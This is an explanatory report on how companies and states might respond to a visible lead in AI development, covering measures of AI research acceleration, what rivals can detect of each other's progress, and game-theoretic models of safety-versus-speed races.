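# How rivals respond to visible AI progress: coordination, hacking, military threats and economic embargoes

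## What a visible lead is and how rivals can respond

When one developer of artificial intelligence (AI) visibly pulls ahead, its rivals can propose a common slowdown, work faster themselves, or steal or damage the leader's work. Governments can also threaten force or cut off the supply of chips. They all have fewer options when time is short. Suppose a company releases a model that finds and exploits software flaws far better than any competing model, and its rivals expect another jump of the same size in two weeks. In that time, the competing companies can bring a release forward and phone each other, and their governments can brief ministers and call in the leader's executives, but nobody can build a data centre or negotiate a treaty.

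The first half of this case resembles a real one. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes the release of Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, as a significant jump in the cybersecurity capabilities of leading models. The second half is still hypothetical. In the scenarios that most concern IFP, jumps at least that large arrive every week or every day.

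A developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached, and a lead is the distance between one developer or country and the next, measured in capability or time. If progress speeds up, the same three-month lead is a larger gap in capability than it was a year earlier. A lead is visible to the extent that rivals can detect it. They can rarely detect all of it, because developers usually have stronger models than the ones they release.

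Racing means developing AI as fast as possible because rivals might get ahead. Pacing means limiting the speed of development so that safety work can keep up. The term "pacing" became common in July 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing automated AI development internationally. IFP finds the term vague and proposes a narrower version. Analysts would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, and at what threshold. A developer that crossed a threshold would then have reason to move computing power and staff from that research to safety work or to spreading existing capabilities more widely. Development under such a rule could still be much faster than it is today, so two developers can both promise to pace and mean quite different speeds.

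A lead in AI is more alarming than a lead in most other products because it might grow by itself. AI that improves AI could cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability. This might end in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Whoever builds it first might gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

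Whether AI can confer such an advantage is open to doubt. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far richer and better armed, and that China is a much stronger opponent than any of those. But a government that believes its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage has the same motive to strike whether or not it is right. Mateusz writes that an American bid for dominance might provoke China to try to hinder it, start a matching project or, in the extreme case, launch a pre-emptive strike.

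### Speeds of takeoff

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) sorted the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, which he called takeoff, by how long it takes. As *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, sets out, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The speed follows from a simple ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

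A system's rate of improvement is its optimization power, the effort that goes into making it smarter, divided by its recalcitrance, how hard it is to improve. In an intelligence explosion, optimization power grows because the system supplies more and more of the effort. If recalcitrance rises just as quickly, because the easy gains come first, the rate of improvement stays flat.

Bostrom was interested in the speed of a takeoff partly because it affects who can still act. A slow takeoff leaves time to build new institutions. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that a takeoff over hours or days is unlikely, but concedes that it would leave time for almost nothing, and that no existing institution could check the system's growth.

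A timescale of weeks falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate cases. A rival with two weeks can do a good deal if it already has the means. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, thirteen days passed between President Kennedy's first briefing and the Soviet announcement that the missiles would leave, and both governments worked throughout with ships, aircraft and communication channels they already had. Slower instruments, such as treaties and major legislation, would take too long. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia took about a year to negotiate and another ten months to go from signature to entry into force, and the European Union needed more than three years to turn the proposal for its AI Act into a law in force. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that an intelligence explosion would require decisions far faster than our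 institutions were designed to make them, with little room for long deliberation or trial and error.

### The responses and their timescales

The table lists six responses. Its timescales are order-of-magnitude estimates based on what each response involves, and nobody has measured them for AI.

| Response | Who can do it | Preparation it needs | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborate | Companies, within competition law; states | Little for a joint statement; months or years for limits that outsiders can check | Days for a voluntary pause; months or more for a verified agreement |
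| Speed up | Companies and states | Spare computing power, staff, a model already in training | Days for releasing a finished model; months for training a new one |
| Steal | States through their intelligence services; companies and criminals only unlawfully | Months or years to gain access, unless the thief already has it | Hours or days to copy files; days or weeks to put them to use |
| Sabotage | States, usually in secret; companies only unlawfully | Months or years to find a way in and build the means | Hours or days once it begins; the delay to the victim may last weeks or months |
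| Threaten force | States | Forces within reach, and a demand that the leader could meet | Hours or days |
| Impose an embargo | States; a company can only refuse its own customers | Legal powers, and agreement among the countries that make the goods | Days to issue an order; months or years to slow a developer that has chips in stock |

Speeding up is the only response on this list that a company can carry out alone, lawfully and within days. Its executives can release a model they had held back, skip a round of testing, or shift computing power from customers to research. They need no one else's consent, which is one reason to expect rivals to race if they have made no other arrangements.

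Rivals that agree to a pause can stop their training runs at once, but it takes longer to give each side grounds to believe that the other has stopped. Methods for verifying that parties are keeping to an agreement on AI training hardly exist yet. IFP wants the US government to pay for prototypes, including a fully verifiable data centre, and to use its talks with China to prepare verification measures in advance. Competition law also restricts agreements between rival companies to hold back their output. Calls for joint limits nonetheless come from inside the leading firms. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026) that on 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published internal figures on an unreleased model, warned that AI might greatly speed up the development of new AI as early as 2027, and urged developers to set common upper limits.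 His announcement also gave OpenAI's competitors new evidence of its progress.

Theft ranges from copying a model's weights to distillation. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. A company that breaks into a competitor's servers to copy them commits a crime, but an intelligence service that does so abroad usually acts with its own government's authority. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. It requires only access to a public product, though it often breaches the terms of use. IFP asks US agencies to counter both, and says the government and its research centres have yet to agree on security guidelines for protecting weights.

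States control most of the coercive responses, but the law limits even them. A government can order an embargo under its own laws, but the United Nations Charter forbids the threat of force in most circumstances, and covert sabotage depends more on secrecy than on legal right. Some strategists want states to threaten sabotage openly to deter any bid for dominance. A company that wants to coerce a rival has to persuade a government to act, which takes time and leaves the decision to officials who may understand the technology poorly. IFP considers US policymakers ill-equipped to measure or forecast the pace of AI research and recommends that intelligence agencies collect better information on foreign developers.

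If a rival has two weeks to act, its options depend largely on what it did in the preceding years. A state that already has spies inside the leader's suppliers can steal or sabotage at once. One that has spent those years developing inspection methods and a working channel to the leader's government can offer a deal that the leader might trust. A state that has done neither can still speed up its own AI development and make threats.

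### How fast progress is now

Current measurements do not show the frontier moving by large jumps every two weeks. The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, then tested models on the same ones. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling about every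 3.6 months.

At that rate, two weeks is roughly an eighth of the doubling time, so the horizon grows by about 9%. Competitors would struggle to notice such a change, let alone treat it as an emergency. The present doubling time would have to halve three times for the horizon to double every two weeks.

The trend looks more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR (2026) updated its pool of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, so a difference of a few weeks between two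 reports is weak evidence that progress has changed speed.

A larger doubt is whether this progress extends to work that can't be checked automatically. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three measures, but all three lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can verify answers and developers can train models against them. METR asked models to design evaluations that its own staff might use. According to Faisal, the staff judged none good enough, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates of models' time horizons with data on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A rival who judged a lead by the public charts alone could badly overestimate what the leader's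 models do in practice.

Figures on AI's share of AI research bear more directly on an intelligence explosion. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, reported that the company's model Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, but ran none of it with full autonomy. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew some 15,000 tasks from internal records, Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model graded the degree of automation. The rise amounts to a doubling in less than six weeks, the fastest rate among these figures, but it is a poor guide to the speed of progress. A share cannot pass 100%, it can jump when models cross one threshold of competence on many tasks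 at once, and Anthropic's own model graded this one.

OpenAI's results are mixed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and people still set the company's research priorities. Two months later, its measurements showed agents completing 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. The same agents failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently. Evidently, an agent that sometimes completes tasks lasting several days can still fail at tasks lasting a few hours.

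More work by AI does not necessarily mean faster progress, and the most direct test of that link is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

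A doubled rate of progress is still well short of an explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two claims that readers of the assessment tended to merge. He finds the new evidence strong for the claim that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate for the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The second claim depends on a loop in which more capable models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces more capable models. Davidson asks whether this loop can speed up even with a fixed stock of computing power. The doubling so far counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop the loop early, but the shortage could still limit it later.

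All these measurements cover change over months. Progress over days or weeks is a hypothetical to examine, and a single developer would need a much stronger feedback loop than anyone has yet observed to achieve it. Rivals might still see jumps two weeks apart without such a loop. A release can reveal many months of internal work in a single day, and several developers close to the frontier can advance it every few weeks by releasing in turn, even if each improves at the present pace.

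## What rivals can see of each other's progress, and how soon

A rival can respond only to a lead it knows about, and it usually finds out late. Deployment lag is the time between a developer gaining a capability internally and showing it publicly. Detection lag is the time between a change in a developer's work and a rival learning of it. For a rival that relies on public releases, detection lag is at least as long as deployment lag. Leaks and spying can shorten detection lag. It grows when people overlook what is public, as many investors and officials did with the Chinese company DeepSeek in late 2024.

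### Releases and published results

Competitors learn more from a release than from any other public signal. They can test the new model within hours, and independent evaluators usually post scores within days. But the tests do not show how long the developer has had the model or what the developer has built since.

Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, can make unequal models look equal. On MMLU, a long-used test of general knowledge, frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. Differences within such a narrow range could be random noise, according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

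Developers' own figures can differ from independent tests. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, IFP, 2026) notes that Anthropic's benchmarking put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a similar discrepancy in METR's study of Anthropic. Scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Even a real jump can mislead rivals, because a developer that trains a much larger model may get a single large gain and then return to its old rate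 of progress.

The United States has a clearer view of China's AI models than China has of American ones. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that many Chinese companies release their models' weights along with detailed technical reports, while most top American models are available only through paid services. American developers can therefore download these Chinese models and examine their internals, while Chinese developers can usually study American models only by prompting them and analyzing the responses.

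Companies also disclose progress because investors or safety rules require it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reported that Anthropic stated in its filing for a share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold requires that capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that automation be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its study, judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

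News of this kind crosses borders quickly. METR published its study on 5 November 2026, and AP (2026) reported the main result the same day. By the morning of 7 November, 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) had given Chinese readers a long account that included the scores of unreleased models. It also said that Anthropic's progress was completely out of control and that superintelligence might be four months away, although METR had stressed how uncertain its estimate was. An official in Beijing who read only the Chinese article would have learned of the acceleration within two days, but in an exaggerated form.

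### Chips, data centres and staff

Large data centres take a year or more to build and need planning permits, power connections and a lot of land, so rivals can often track their construction by satellite long before they open. Rivals can learn about planned investment even earlier from company budgets. Chan contrasted Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone.

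Such figures show roughly how much computing power a country will have, but not what its developers do with it. The same chips can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. Sales records are also incomplete. Chan lists chip smuggling, the use of data centres abroad and more efficient methods among the likely reasons Chinese developers have stayed close behind despite export controls. Fist and colleagues want the US government to track where American chips go, and its intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power without the other side's cooperation.

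Advances in chipmaking can stay hidden for longer. Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines are used to make the most advanced chips. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype of one early that year.

Hiring reveals a company's intentions better than its results. When Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI and other competitors in mid-2025 for a new superintelligence laboratory, outsiders could see within days that it meant to catch up, but not how well the new team was doing. Researchers who move also bring some idea of which methods worked at their old employer, but confidentiality agreements limit what they may pass on, and the knowledge soon goes out of date.

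### Leaks and intelligence gathering

Leaks can warn rivals about a model before its release, but they seldom include measurements of its capabilities. On 25 July 2025, The Information reported that at least one person who had used the unreleased GPT-5 had reacted extremely positively. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so competitors had thirteen days' notice, based on very little evidence.

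A leak with more sources can still be vague about capability. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen people, who described a widening gap between the power of AI and human control over it. A rival can infer that both companies have unreleased models stronger than their public ones, but not how much stronger. It should also allow for motive, since worried employees may stress the danger and a company raising money has little reason to deny that its next model is powerful.

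Intelligence services can in principle see much more. One with access to a developer's internal messages could read test results the day they came in. How often this happens is not public, so outsiders cannot estimate how soon rivals learn of new results. After a leak involving Mythos, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) judged that Anthropic's security did not appear good enough to safeguard dangerous capabilities. The US government also has a lawful source that other governments lack, a programme that gives it access to new American models 30 days early. A state without good sources may learn of a rival's lead too late to deter the rival from pursuing it.

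### The gap between internal and released models

The best evidence on what developers withhold comes from METR's work at Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment. Because of Anthropic's redactions, METR could publish only part of what it saw.

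One measure that survived is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into a single score. According to 新智元, METR listed four unreleased models, three of them from summer and autumn 2026. The newest, "Model 4", scored 178.6, compared with 174.5 for Opus 5.5, the best public model in the comparison.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart to compare internal and public models day by day from late February to late September. The internal models led by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 allowing for a period when Anthropic rolled back a public model. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier gained about 15 points a year on its own index from 2024. If Anthropic's version has a similar scale, 5 points is about four months of progress at that rate, or about two months at the faster rate METR measured. The chart dates each internal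 model from when most employees could use it, so a small research team may have been further ahead.

OpenAI has published less, but one of its managers described the same advantage. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex coding product, as saying that the model Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before general release. He wrote that it had raised productivity so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months. This is one manager's impression, and he shared it only after customers had the model too.

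Developers' public accounts of their internal progress may be accurate but incomplete. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research, though by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders read this on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because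 it relied on a small staff survey.

Rivals could come to see less of each other's progress. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, people at Anthropic and OpenAI are now debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Rivals would then lose their best source of evidence about these models just when they most needed it. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes barring developers from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. This would make progress easier to see and slow it down, but it would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

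### Measured leads

The two leading American companies are close, and their order depends on the test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on its benchmark index. Epoch also gave both models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. OpenAI's model averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's. Neither result measures how many weeks one company is ahead of the other.

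The lead between countries is easier to express in time, because a Chinese model eventually reaches the score that an American one reached earlier. Using this method, Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. In April, Chan put the lag of China's top models at "several months or more", citing a wide range of industry benchmarks. Both estimates compare released models. If American developers typically hold back two to four months of progress, the real gap is larger than these estimates suggest, unless Chinese developers hold back as much.

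### The DeepSeek-R1 surprise

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming, and anyone could download its weights. On 27 January the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered. That evening President Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. The next day the White House said the National Security Council was examining the implications, and on 30 January Italy's data-protection authority ordered a block on the app.

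Most of what alarmed investors in late January 2025 had been public for weeks. DeepSeek had previewed its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, about ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1, and claimed similar results. On 26 December it released V3, the model on which R1 was built, with a technical report. The report gave the number of chips, 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and a cost of about $5.6 million for the final training run. That cost figure shook investors a month later. Many misread it as the cost of the whole project, although the report stated that it excluded earlier research and experiments.

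Specialists were less surprised. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 was the more important advance, that his company had noticed it at the time, and that its low cost fitted an existing trend. He wrote this after the crash and had reason to play down a competitor, but the dates of DeepSeek's publications support his claim that a careful reader could have known about the advance earlier. A rival laboratory needed perhaps a day to notice it. Markets and heads of government took closer to a month, until the app reached the top of Apple's American download chart, a sign of progress that anyone could understand.

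DeepSeek's case also shows how a surprise leaves less time to respond. Officials who had ignored a month of evidence had to form a view within a day or two, based on news reports and a falling share price.

### Two proofs on one day

The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is found by multiplying together one entry from each row and column, then adding up the products for every possible choice of entries. A computer can quickly find the determinant of a large table, which is the same sum with some of the products subtracted. The proofs establish that, for ordinary numbers, no method using only additions and multiplications can find the permanent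 in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. Both companies supplied versions that the proof checker Lean can verify.

If Anthropic had been the only company to publish, commentators would reasonably have credited it with a clear lead in mathematics, but OpenAI's release on the same day gave them reason not to.

The shared date does not establish that the two companies found their proofs at the same time. OpenAI may have had its proof for weeks and released it once Anthropic's appeared. It may also have found the proof more quickly because it knew that one existed. Either way, OpenAI was probably not far behind on this problem, and nobody could have learned that from Anthropic's release alone. But matching Anthropic on one famous problem does not show that OpenAI could match it in other work, such as running experiments or attacking computer networks.

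### What could stay hidden

Within days, rivals could see a released model's abilities, a published proof, a fall in prices, or a threshold that a company must disclose to investors. They could see a new data centre months before it was used for training. On present evidence, an internal model could stay hidden for two to four months. A better training method could stay hidden for longer, because it needs no new buildings and users may never learn why a model improved.

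An intelligence explosion that ran on existing chips would be mostly hidden from rivals. If a developer made a large jump in capability every two weeks and released its models with the present delay, it would make four to eight more jumps before the public saw the first. Its rivals could learn of the lead in time only from a leak, a spy or the developer itself. Because they know this, a few months without visible progress from a competitor would not reassure them much.

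## Models of what rivals do when they learn who is ahead

Game theorists have found that learning about a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous as well as calm it. If developers race only because they overestimate each other, openness should calm them. In 1947 Newsweek quoted Albert Einstein as saying that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But two teams that discover they are nearly level have a strong reason to cut corners. The models rest on simplified assumptions, so they cannot predict what any company will do, but they can be used to identify the conditions under which a visible lead makes a race safer or more dangerous.

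### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so each team's score is

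score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, since they never finish.

A team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a measure of how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

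The score is capability minus safety, so both are measured on the same scale. A leader with a capability lead of 0.3 can choose a safety level 0.3 higher than its rival's and still tie. The 0.3 does not mean 30% more capability or any number of months, and nobody knows how to convert a real lead into these units.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. It would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays whenever

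s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e. A higher level would tempt the second team to overtake, and a lower one would add risk without improving the leader's chances, because it is already winning. If Δ/e is greater than 1, the leader chooses complete safety. These choices form an equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing only its own choice.

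With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is only 0.5, the leader can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The second team could still win by cutting its safety to just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would then be about 0.3, the same as it gets by losing (half of 0.6).

The danger is greatest when the teams are almost level. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 95% with a lead of 0.05 and zero with a lead of 1. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, which suggested a close race. By this logic, that was worse news for safety than a proof from only one company would have been.

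### Three information conditions

Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which no team knows even its own. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety because differences in capability usually decide the race, but when μ is small, a team can easily win by skimping.

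If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all n teams face the same choice and pick the same safety level, s. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing by s × e, so the cut raises the team's expected payoff by εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds risk, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

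If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can guess that it is probably ahead, so it takes more care. With two teams, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. A weak team takes large risks, but it wins only if its rival is even weaker.

The table applies the report's formulas to two teams. Each figure is the chance of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have.

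| Maximum capability and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition. Once teams know their own capabilities, learning each other's can raise or lower the risk. At an enmity of 1, it never lowers the risk. With two teams, the risk is the same whether capabilities are private or public up to μ = 1, and above that, it is higher when they are public. At any lower enmity, public knowledge reduces the risk when μ is small and increases it once μ passes a threshold. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, the threshold is μ = 5/3, which is why public knowledge has opposite effects in the second and fourth rows of the table.

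The threshold exists because, as μ grows, high risk becomes unlikely faster when capabilities are private than when they are public. With private capabilities, risk is high only if every team is weak, whereas with public capabilities it is enough for the top two teams to be close.

All these figures are averages, and the effect of disclosure in a single race depends on what the teams learn. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, public knowledge raises the average risk from 33% to 42%. But in a quarter of these races, the teams would learn that they are at least 1 apart, and the leader would then choose complete safety.

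Adding teams usually raises the risk. When capabilities are public and μ and e are both 1, the risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. The exception is when capabilities are private and matter a great deal, because a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

Enmity is the easiest of these quantities to influence. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every team to donate part of the prize if it wins. If both teams pledge half and value donated money half as much as money they keep, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 2/3. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster then falls from 70% to 55%. The pledge works only if the teams believe that the winner will pay, but after winning, it may be powerful enough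 to refuse.

### When the best team may not win

In this model, a team that is ahead by the smallest margin wins for certain. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, rebuilt the race to include it. Two states compete for a dangerous military technology. Each has a performance, k, equal to its capability minus its safety, and the first state wins with probability

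1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂)))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. If the first state's performance is 0.3 higher, it wins 57% of the time at m = 1, 82% at m = 5 and 95% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the results of Armstrong and colleagues return.

Less decisive races are usually safer, because a state has little reason to give up safety for an advantage that barely improves its odds. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. For an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge when m is above 6, and safer when it is below. States that know they are equally capable compete fiercely if a small advantage settles the race, but they quickly become more careful as luck plays a larger part. A state that knows only its own capability adjusts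 much less. As m grows without limit, the earlier formulas give a risk of about 49% whether capabilities are public or private, so at these values of enmity and maximum capability, openness does little harm in an almost perfectly decisive race.

The finding that information worsens a race therefore applies mainly to the race's late stages, when researchers know what to do and effort reliably produces results. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the change with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb. The government increased funding sharply, and scientists worked in secret.

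AI developers may come to see their own race as decisive in the same way. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the faster states expect progress to be, the more decisive they believe the race is. In 2023 they warned that hype could create needless risk, citing a survey in which experts expected it to take decades for AI to outperform humans at every job. Rivals who believe OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher will act as if small advantages matter, even if the date proves wrong.

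Two extensions of the basic model give worse results. In the basic model, only the winner can cause a disaster. The first extension lets the loser run dangerous tests too, so each state bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness and chooses less safety. When nobody knows any capability and enmity is 1, making the two states equally responsible for overall safety halves the level each chooses, unless it was already at the maximum. This version fits AI better, because trailing developers also train and release powerful models. The second extension lets states differ in how much they fear a disaster, and a careful state lowers its own safety when it faces a reckless one.

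The historical evidence for the model is thinner. Emery-Xu and colleagues sort four cases by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap was large. Their example of a large gap under private information is the missile race of the late 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", the US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Their example of a small gap under public information is the space race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed Soviet progress, and the United States put up a satellite four months later. But Sputnik flew on a version of the Soviet intercontinental missile, so the same two countries, working on much the same rocket in the same months, appear in opposite categories. The cases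 illustrate how the mechanism might work but are a weak test of the model.

A large lead may also do less to calm rivals than these models suggest. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that deploy technologies before learning to make them safe. In the model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the paper, a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. A related model, *The IAEA Solution*, lets the leader share other discoveries in return for the laggard's restraint. When technological pre-eminence brings large rewards, this bargain prevents a race only if the gap is neither too large nor too small.

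### Resources and the number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm chooses whether to enter the race and how to divide its money and staff between speed and safety. In the model, if a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, each devotes a larger share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in catastrophe.

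Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that other firms are racing and that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part. Suppose, as an invented example, that success is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the loser, and that AGI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each firm loses 60. Even a firm sure of winning expects 8 − 12 = −4, so it would prefer that nobody built AGI. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, a firm expects −12 if it stays out and −8 if it enters with an even chance of winning. It therefore enters, provided that doing so adds little to the risk of catastrophe.

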